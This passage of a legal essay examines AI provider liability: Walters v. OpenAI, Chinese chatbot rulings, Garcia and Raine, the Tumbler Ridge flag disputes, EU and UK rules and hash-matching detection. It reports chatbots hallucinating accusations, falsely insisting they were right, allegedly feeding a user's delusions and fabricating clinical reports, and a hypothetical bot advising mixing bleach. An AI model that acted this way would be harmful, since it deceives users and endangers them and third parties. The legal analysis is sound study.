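An American court considered an AI company's precautions in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose board he sat on. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a nationally known radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The accusation was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model makes up. Riehl realised within about 90 minutes that it was untrue and, according to the ABA Journal, never published it.

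Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because Walters could not win on the undisputed evidence. She gave three independent reasons.

First, she held that the text was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. Under OpenAI's terms of use, which AEI quotes, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Riehl also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the information available to his version of ChatGPT.

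Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The ruling, as quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, measured negligence by the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. Walters offered no evidence of what those procedures were or how OpenAI had fallen short. His lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence.

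OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations and called its efforts "industry-leading", and Walters did not contest this. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they were probably false. Because he had not proved negligence, he could not meet this higher standard.

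Third, Walters could not recover any damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had never asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reads the decision as a sign that developers with robust safeguards and clear warnings may defeat defamation claims. That is fair, but the decision is a weak precedent for other injuries because it comes from a trial court and other courts need not follow it. The evidence also concerned OpenAI's general work on reducing errors, and nobody relied on a filter having cleared the answer that Riehl received. The negligence finding also depended heavily on what Walters failed to present. A claimant whose expert identified a cheap precaution that OpenAI had left out would have had a stronger case.

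Goldman also sees a problem with giving credit for industry-leading work. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. But under *The T. J. Hooper*, even the best practice in an industry can fall short of reasonable care. Walters presented nothing that would have let the judge reach that conclusion.

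The warnings would also protect the retailer less. They helped OpenAI because Riehl knew about hallucinations and checked the answer before acting on it, whereas the customer with the limescale remover relied on the answer and was seriously harmed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the real test of disclaimers to come in cases with that kind of reliance and harm, and doubts that courts will keep giving them the same weight as trust in AI grows.

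### Which measures Chinese courts have counted

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered a similar error in a ruling that became public in January 2026. A user had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the company and lost. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise on the company's behalf. It also held that the service was not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault.

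The court then set the provider's duty according to the type of content. The provider has a strict duty to review for information the law prohibits, such as toxic or illegal material. For ordinary mistakes, it does not have to guarantee accuracy, but it must warn users prominently about the system's limits and use technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. The court credited the company for its warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and beside the conversation, and for its use of retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before answering. It also found that the user had not proved any actual loss.

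The result is close to that in *Walters*, but the court was more definite about what a provider has to do. It also expected direct and timely warnings where a user's major interests are at stake. A general notice at the top of the retailer's chat window might be enough for a mistake about opening hours but not for one about bleach.

In two Chinese copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, courts found a provider's measures inadequate. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator produced pictures of the character. The court found that the operator had failed to provide a way for rights holders to complain, a warning to users about infringement, and labels identifying the images as AI-generated. During the lawsuit the operator added a keyword filter that blocked the character's name, but other prompts related to Ultraman still worked.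 The court ordered the operator to improve the filter until ordinary prompts no longer produced infringing images. However, it took the operator's efforts into account when it set damages at 10,000 yuan, a small fraction of the claim.

In the second case, users of a platform uploaded Ultraman pictures to train small add-on models, which other people could use to make more pictures. The Hangzhou Internet Court found in 2024 that the platform had contributed to infringement, and an appeal court agreed. The judges considered how the platform made money, how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was and what the platform could reasonably have done about it. They expected the platform to act on infringement it should have noticed, but not to screen every upload in advance.

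The Guangzhou case shows a court testing whether a filter works, not just whether one exists. It concerned copyright infringement, which is very different from a case involving chlorine gas, and Chinese rulings of this kind don't bind courts elsewhere.

### The German comparison with search engines

Some German lawyers would model an AI provider's duties on those of internet intermediaries such as search engines. They can point to a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, which suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" when people searched for a certain businessman. The court held that Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but that once someone notified it of an unlawful one, it had to investigate and prevent a repeat.

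For chatbots, this would mean light duties before a complaint and stricter ones after it. The argument in favour is that nobody can check millions of answers individually, but a provider that has received a specific complaint knows what to look for. Evidence of a working general filter would help a provider before the first complaint. Afterwards, the provider would have to show that it had stopped the reported falsehood and close variations of it.

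The main objection is that a search engine mostly points to what other people have written, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. The Hamburg Regional Court took this view in September 2025, in a case where xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued a preliminary injunction. If other courts follow it, a provider could not avoid such an order merely because nobody had complained before.

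A duty that begins with a complaint also does not protect the first person injured. That may be tolerable when the harm is a false statement the provider can correct, but it is harder to defend when the harm is physical and a company could have predicted it from its own product list.

### When the claim is about the product

In product liability cases, courts look more at the safety of what the company supplied than at the company's conduct. They therefore give less weight than in negligence cases to proof that the company chose its filter carefully, and more to proof that a better one was available.

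In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Comparisons of filters can provide evidence of this. On the test by Waibl and colleagues, one filter missed 30.1% of harmful responses and another missed 4.2%. A claimant injured by the type of content tested could argue that the second filter was a feasible alternative. Those figures would not help the poisoned customer, who could instead argue that the alternative design was the same chatbot with a rule against giving advice on mixing chemicals.

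The date of the alternative matters too. As Hurwitz and Lu explain, courts distinguish what the industry knew at the time from what was technically possible, and some accept later standards as evidence that an earlier precaution was feasible. If the retailer adds a rule about bleach the day after the accident, the customer generally cannot use that change to prove fault or a defect under American evidence law. But if the retailer denies that the rule was feasible, the customer may use the change to show that it was.

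All of this depends on whether a chatbot is a product. The leading American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character on the company's app, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had failed to build in protective features and that the harm was foreseeable. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because the risks of such humanlike systems were foreseeable.

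The court allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in its conversations. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way for users to exclude indecent content, which is close to a complaint about filtering. The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

At this early stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or whether better filters would have saved the boy. The case may never produce a judgment on either question. Hurwitz and Lu note January 2026 reports that the parties in *Garcia* and related suits had reached mediated settlements on undisclosed terms. They expect such settlements to slow the growth of precedent but still push companies to change their practices. Other families have sued over chatbots,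 including in *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the company's own flags are central to the allegations.

Ramakrishnan would bring part of product liability into negligence. Under his proposed malfunction doctrine, a claimant could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if an AI model acted in a way that closely resembled a crime or intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. The company could still present its filter to the jury as evidence, but could not use it to end the case early by arguing that nobody had identified the careless step.

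Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose instead that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, to trace the human choices behind it. This would make the filter's design more important in court. But an elaborate design can still fail to address the relevant risk, so courts would have to ask what the safeguards were for as well as how many there were.

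### The European directive and California's AB 316

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

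Three of the directive's rules are especially relevant to filters:

- A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so a vendor cannot rely on a test that left out what ordinary customers would ask.
- If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts in deciding whether it is defective. This could apply to a safety filter sold as a product in its own right.
- A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. A claimant can use a superior filter to help show what safety people could expect, but needs more than a higher score on a benchmark.

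The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the company fails to hand over evidence the court ordered it to disclose. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is much harder than proving that its own filter did not find it.

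It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader injured after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product, and the revised directive's introductory text confirms that information as such is not a product. A company might argue that its chatbot's advice about bleach is also just information. The customer would reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

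California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The retailer therefore can't avoid a claim by saying that nobody told the chatbot to recommend bleach. The statute doesn't change the ordinary standard of care. The retailer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the injury was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the blame, and its filter remains admissible as evidence on those points.

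### Relying on a vendor's filter

The retailer did not build its filter, and under Hand's test it would be unreasonable to expect every shop to repeat the vendor's research. Checking a hate speech classifier properly would be a heavy burden for one retailer, whereas the vendor can do it once for thousands of customers. If the retailer used the documented settings in a language the vendor had tested, and the filter missed a hateful message it was designed to catch, the retailer would have a good argument that it was entitled to rely on the vendor.

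That argument is weaker for risks further from what the vendor promised to cover, and the vendor's list never included household chemicals. The retailer's limescale remover may well carry a printed warning against mixing it with bleach. If so, the retailer had better information about this danger than the vendor did.

Specific knowledge defeats reliance more completely. Suppose a customer complains in March that the chatbot recommended mixing the two products, and the retailer does nothing. Even if there is only a 1 in 100 chance that a repeat will cause a $100,000 injury, any effective precaution costing less than $1,000 is worth taking, and a new instruction takes a few minutes to add. By April, the retailer cannot use the vendor's filter as a defence, because it knows that the filter does not catch this answer.

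A deployer can also lose the benefit of the vendor's testing by changing the filter. If the vendor tested the filter when it was set to block harmful answers, the results are little help to a retailer that has set it only to record them. Hurwitz and Lu expect frequent disputes over whether a given standard addresses the developer, the business using the system or the end user. A vendor's certificate for its model may therefore be irrelevant to how a shop set up its chatbot.

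Courts have held businesses responsible for systems they offer to the public. The operator in the Guangzhou case argued that it only connected users to another company's model, but the court treated it as a provider with its own duties. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about bereavement fares from its website chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why the passenger should have checked the answer against another page of the same website. The decision was on a small claim and binds no other court, but a retailer's customers are more like that passenger than like Riehl, who knew what to distrust.

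The vendor may be liable as well. In *Garcia* the court let claims proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot, and the European directive covers the makers of defective components. Under the directive, a company that sells a product under its own name can also count as its manufacturer, so a retailer that puts its brand on a rented chatbot might too. The vendor's best defence would be that it had stated plainly what its filter covered and that the retailer used it for something else. If the vendor had advertised the filter as making any customer service chatbot safe, the retailer would have had much better reason to trust it.

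## When a filter's records show what a company knew

A customer who complains in March about the bleach advice gives the retailer knowledge of the danger. The filter's log can also give the retailer that knowledge, because it records flags as well as passes. A company that produces its log to prove that the filter was running has to expect the other side to read the flags too.

Suppose a man spends three weeks writing to the retailer's chatbot about hurting a neighbour, and then attacks him. The retailer had set its filter to annotate content without blocking it. The log, which no employee opened, holds fourteen entries for the man's account, each with a date, the category "violence", a high severity rating and a field showing that the filter blocked nothing.

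The neighbour's lawyers would use the category to argue foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. A company only rents a detector for violent messages if it expects to receive some. The dates and severities would support a claim that the shop knew about this man before the attack. The last field would help show that the shop could have acted, since the same software can block.

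How much a flag proves depends on how often flags are right. In the retailer's month of outputs, only 900 of the 10,890 flags were right, or about 8%, so a single flag is weak evidence. In the conversations that were already risky, 180 of 188 flags were right, or 96%. Fourteen flags from one account are much stronger evidence than one, though not fourteen times as strong, because one odd phrase can set off a filter repeatedly.

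### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

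The Raines' case doesn't depend on any one score. OpenAI could argue that many of the flags were false alarms, since more than half scored 50% or less, but it would be hard to dismiss 23 messages near the top of the scale and a weekly number of flags that had multiplied since December.

The Raines present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but in their account of the flags they don't explain how their lawyers obtained the scores. The lawyers may have run Adam's messages through OpenAI's moderation service themselves. If so, the figures show how the filter would have scored the messages, and only OpenAI's internal logs can show what its systems recorded and when.

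The Raines allege in their complaint that the flags prompted no action. They say that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, directed Adam to help or sent the messages to a human reviewer, but that its systems never stopped a conversation. They acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers.

Adam's last photograph, of a noose, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. That score would be a weak defence for OpenAI if hundreds of flags came before it, particularly as the Raines allege that the company's technology could also analyse whole conversations.

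To show that OpenAI was able to act, the Raines point out that ChatGPT declines to supply the full text of a copyrighted book and refused to make Adam an image of a famous person. They allege that OpenAI's rules required the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but only to "take extra care" with suicide. This is good evidence of technical ability but weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have done, because wrongly refusing a request for song lyrics barely inconveniences a user, while cutting off a suicidal teenager may do harm. Sending the conversation to a person would have avoided that problem.

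In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, the family also alleges that OpenAI loosened these rules over time. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and not to quit the conversation, and in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing doesn't prove that the change caused the increase, because Adam might have written more anyway if his condition was worsening. But a company that has just relaxed a safety rule has a particular reason to monitor the messages its filter flags.

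The amended complaint also cites two test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In a category covering self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% on single questions and 73.5% in longer conversations. The figures come from a document OpenAI published in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so they don't establish what the company knew while he was alive.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also wrote that when content got through that it should have blocked, this was usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. That might explain the 0% score. Since that post, OpenAI has had notice that a pass can be wrong in the conversations that matter most.

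OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Particle News' *openai disputes liability in teen suicide case*, it denied that ChatGPT caused the death, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had misused the service and that he already had risk factors. It also invoked Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

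The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took care, but they also bear on what it knew. If ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help more than 100 times, the system had detected signs of a crisis about that often. The misuse argument has a similar problem, because a company that runs a self-harm classifier expects some users to write about self-harm. Causation may be OpenAI's better defence. The Raines would have to show that a reasonable response to the flags would probably have saved their son, however many flags there were. There is no reported ruling on liability.

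### Flags that people reviewed

In their account of the flags, the Raines do not identify any employee who read them. In two other disputes, OpenAI staff allegedly read the flagged conversations and then made the wrong decision.

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. According to one lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

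The victims allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, judged them a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Thirty complaints from September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the head of that team had no part in "our original referral decision" and that public relations played no role. Kwon thereby accepted that there was a decision. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

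British Columbia has also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI wants the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' cases. It first argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its argument on the merits became public in early December. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

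OpenAI also denies that an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), the company says that she disliked the new version after several cautious answers and that her use then fell by more than 90%. If so, the safeguards may have worked better in the final months than the victims claim.

It matters how many of the 1,800 refusals came from the second account. A model can refuse a request without flagging it for human review, so OpenAI's software could have refused her repeatedly while its staff did not know the account existed. The victims' lawyers would then ask why so many refusals alerted nobody.

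So far the court has ruled on whether the records should stay secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had argued against release, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed narrow redactions, including for conversations about weapons and explosives. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

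A woman suing in San Francisco as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports her allegation that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated his account. She alleges that the flag was right, but that a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided that the suspension was a mistake and reversed the flag.

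Doe says the reviewer had ample information to act on. The man's ChatGPT account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A San Francisco County judge has since ruled that the account must stay blocked, but the ruling does not decide whether OpenAI owes Doe damages.

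If Doe proves these facts, OpenAI will struggle to deny that it knew about the man. It might argue that someone checking for mass casualty weapons could reasonably find none and restore the account. That would explain why OpenAI reversed the flag, but not why it decided to do nothing about a list of named people.

### Whether knowledge creates a duty to warn

A company that knows about a danger isn't liable for staying silent unless the law required it to act. American courts generally don't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence, but they make exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take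 reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it is not in a psychotherapist's position, and the argument has considerable merit. A therapist is trained, knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI has an enormous number of users, many of whom write thrillers or say things in anger.

In American law, someone who takes on the job of protecting others can have a duty to do it carefully, even if they were free not to start. OpenAI employs investigators to assess threats, and after the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in April 2026, it said publicly that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That statement came after the shooting, so the victims would need evidence of what OpenAI had undertaken to do in June 2025, and they may also have to show that somebody relied on that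 undertaking.

The *Tarasoff* rule fits the stalking case better than Tumbler Ridge, because Doe alleges that the chats named the people in danger. The Tumbler Ridge victims allege a threat to "real people", which may not be specific enough. But they also accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack through ChatGPT's answers. If a court accepted that ChatGPT had contributed to the danger, OpenAI would no longer be a bystander, and the comparison with therapists would matter less.

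In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no means of knowing the gunman's intentions and that the law didn't oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lack of knowledge would be much harder to argue in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already banned the shooter's first account. A victim's widow opposes the free speech defence that OpenAI has also raised in the Florida litigation, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

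### Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge

Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. Under that approach, a flag that no employee has read doesn't give the company actual knowledge. In Tumbler Ridge and the stalking case, OpenAI had actual knowledge by the time an employee read the conversations.

Negligence also covers what a company should have known. A shop that leaves a customer's warning letter unopened can't defend itself by saying that nobody read it. The fourteen flags in the retailer's log resemble that letter because the retailer turned on the filter to find such messages. But they are less reliable than a letter the customer meant as a warning, since more than nine in ten of the filter's flags are false alarms.

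Some flags trigger an automatic response, such as a ban, before anyone reads them. A company that cites the ban as its own precaution can hardly claim it had no knowledge of the reason for it. It can fairly say, however, that closing an account requires less certainty than calling the police.

The most sensible approach is to treat an unread flag as a reason to look, and ask how strong a reason it was. One medium-severity flag among thousands may not justify opening a private conversation, but 23 scores above 90% for a user whose stored profile gave his age as 16, as the Raines allege, almost certainly would. A court would still have to decide what someone who read the conversation should have done next.

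### The EU's rules on knowledge and detection

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it quickly removes or blocks it after learning of it. For protection against a claim for damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. If a filter flags illegal content and nobody reads the flag, the company might therefore lack actual knowledge but still lose its protection against damages. It is unsettled whether a company can be "aware" of something that only its software has registered.

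The act's introductory text adds that a company can gain knowledge through its own investigations as well as through complaints, but that general awareness of illegal material on its service isn't enough. The EU's Court of Justice has asked whether a diligent business would have recognised the illegality.

Suppose the retailer lets customers post reviews with photographs. If a photograph's hash matches a known child abuse image, that file is almost certainly illegal, and the retailer is very close to knowing so. If the filter flags a review as "hate, medium", somebody has to read it before the retailer knows whether it is illegal, because plenty of hateful writing is lawful.

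Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose this protection solely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. The article doesn't protect a failure to act on what the search finds. The Court of Justice took a similar view of software that detects copyright infringement in a 2021 case about YouTube, holding that such software doesn't by itself give a platform knowledge of its videos.

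Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation on these companies to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. A claimant therefore can't argue that the retailer should have checked every review, only that it should have dealt with the ones it knew about.

These articles don't fit chatbots well, because Article 6 protects a company that stores what its users supply, and a chatbot writes its own answers. In the Grok case, the Hamburg court treated such an answer as the company's own statement. Adam Raine's messages were user content, but his parents are suing largely over the chatbot's replies.

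Article 18 of the act also imposes something close to a duty to warn. A hosting company must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If a rule like this had governed the Tumbler Ridge cases, the parties would be arguing about what OpenAI's staff suspected in June 2025 rather than whether OpenAI resembles a therapist.

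### Whether liability teaches companies not to look

If flags can count against a company, it may prefer to have fewer of them. It could raise the threshold, turn off annotations, delete its logs every week or never install a filter. According to the Raines' figures, a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags instead of 377 for the same messages from Adam.

American law once created this incentive. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory posts, partly because Prodigy screened posts with software and moderators. In 1991 another court had dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe, a rival service that did not review what it carried. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 largely to stop the law from penalising companies for moderating. Ramakrishnan raises a similar objection, warning that liability can discourage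 developers from investigating risks.

Companies do have an incentive not to look, but they gain less from not looking than the objection suggests. Adam's parents found his conversations on his own devices, and anyone with a transcript can run it through a classifier afterwards. A company that kept no flags could therefore face much the same scores in court, with no records to show that it had tried to prevent the harm. It would also give up the kind of evidence that helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

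Other rules more directly penalise a company for not looking. A negligent company is answerable for what a reasonable check would have found. The American doctrine of wilful blindness, which comes from criminal law, treats a person as knowing something if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that deletes logs when it expects a lawsuit risks court sanctions, and in some cases the jury may assume the missing records were unfavourable. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Some laws also require detection tools.

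The objection is strongest where a company is liable only for what it actually knows and has no duty to find out, because each flag that an employee reads then adds to the company's legal exposure. Article 7 removes part of the problem by protecting the search itself. Courts could reduce it further by asking what the company did about the serious flags instead of treating the number of flags as proof of fault.

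### The privacy cost of reading flags

A company could avoid unread flags by reading all of them, but its users would lose privacy. If the retailer's staff reviewed every flagged item, they would read about eleven harmless ones for every harmful one, and most of the harmless ones would be about late parcels. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages, and some would stop if they expected an employee to read what they wrote, perhaps including those who most needed help. A mistaken referral could also send armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel.

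Stored conversations are also available to people the user never thought about. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal magistrate judge again declined to withdraw an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data, and that they shouldn't keep it longer than they need it.

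A company that follows this advice will have less evidence that it responded to a flag. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations early but keep a short record of each serious flag, with its date, its score and what the company did. That would preserve some evidence of diligence, but without the conversation nobody could check whether the flag was right or the response was sensible.

Companies can also limit how much their staff read. If the Raines' figures are correct, a rule that sent reviewers only messages scoring above 90% would have selected 23 messages in about seven months, and any one of them could have led a reviewer to look at the rest. The rule would have missed the final photograph, and reviewers would have far more than 23 messages to read across all of ChatGPT's users. They would also have to make the right decision about what they read, and the plaintiffs in Tumbler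 Ridge and San Francisco allege that OpenAI failed to do so.

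## Statutory safe harbours and duties to use detection technology

Some laws require or recommend detection tools, and some of them protect a company that uses such tools properly. A statute can reward a company for installing a particular tool, for making reasonable efforts, or for running a wider process of testing and risk management. A company can prove that it installed a tool with an invoice, but to prove effort or process it needs records of what it tested, what it found and what it changed.

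None of the laws compared here, from the UK, India, the European Union, Texas and Colorado, protects a company merely for having a filter. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest. Its regulator, Ofcom, recommends specific technologies, and a company that follows all the relevant recommendations has a safe harbour.

### The Online Safety Act, step by step

The Act applies to search engines and to user-to-user services, where one user may encounter what another has uploaded or generated. The retailer's chatbot is not a user-to-user service, because customers don't see each other's chats. The Act also exempts customer reviews of a shop's own goods. A better example is a small file-sharing site where people post public links to folders of photographs.

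The site must first assess the risk that people will use it for illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and then take proportionate steps against the risks it found. The assessment helps determine which of Ofcom's measures apply, so a site that underrates its risk may wrongly conclude that it needs no detection tool. Ofcom has criticised some companies' assessments.

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, the law treats a provider that follows all the relevant measures in an Ofcom code of practice as complying with the corresponding duties. A provider may choose other measures instead, but it must record them and explain how they meet the duties.

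A file-sharing site that follows every relevant measure in Ofcom's codes has a safe harbour. If an abusive image gets through because nobody had added its hash to the database, Ofcom cannot find a breach of the duty on the basis of that image. But the codes also cover matters such as content moderation and complaints, so a site with excellent hash matching and no working complaints system would not qualify.

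A company outside the safe harbour has a harder time showing that it complies. Departing from a code does not in itself make a provider liable, and in a formal case Ofcom has to find a breach of the Act. But Ofcom (2026) warned in September that companies without hash matching for intimate images "must prove" that they curb the spread of such images by equally effective means. To prove this convincingly, the file-sharing site would need to know how many images hash matching would have caught. The easiest way to find out is to run hash matching, which would leave the site little reason not to follow the code.

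### Hash matching for intimate images

Ofcom decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching for these images, and the measure took effect on 30 September. It covers three groups:

- services at high risk of intimate image abuse that mainly host pornography, that store and share files, or that have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- large user-to-user services at medium or high risk
- large general search services, which the law firm Wiggin includes in its list of those affected, whatever their level of risk

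The small file-sharing site is therefore covered if its risk is high. A photography forum with the same risk and 500,000 UK users is not covered, but it still has the underlying duty to take proportionate steps.

Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) states that the aim is for services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading third-party database. Under the code itself, the database should contain hashes of a significant number of original images, be updated regularly and be protected against tampering. A site that learns of an abusive image missing from its databases should take reasonable steps to get the hash added.

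Someone who fears that a picture will spread can create its hash on their own device and send StopNCII only the hash. They don't have to show the picture to strangers, but the database operator can't check what it shows. Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation worried that unverified hashes would catch innocent images. Under the code, a site should therefore review an upload the first time it matches an unverified hash. The site may remove later matches automatically if it is confident enough in the system's results.

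The code recommends that sites use perceptual hashing, which also finds altered copies, and strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of abusive images it finds (100% minus the miss rate).

Suppose people upload 200 altered copies of known abusive images to the site in a month. On a strict setting, the system finds 160 of them and wrongly matches 10 innocent pictures, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 94%. On a looser setting, it finds 190 but wrongly matches 310, so recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 38%. If moderators check every match, the looser setting requires 330 more checks and catches 30 more abusive images, which may well be worth the extra work. If the site removes every match automatically, the looser setting removes 310 innocent pictures.

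Ofcom expects sites to take account of these differences, including their own ability to spot false matches, to review the balance at least every six months, and to keep a written record of how they struck it. A site that switched on the tool and did nothing more would not have taken the measure.

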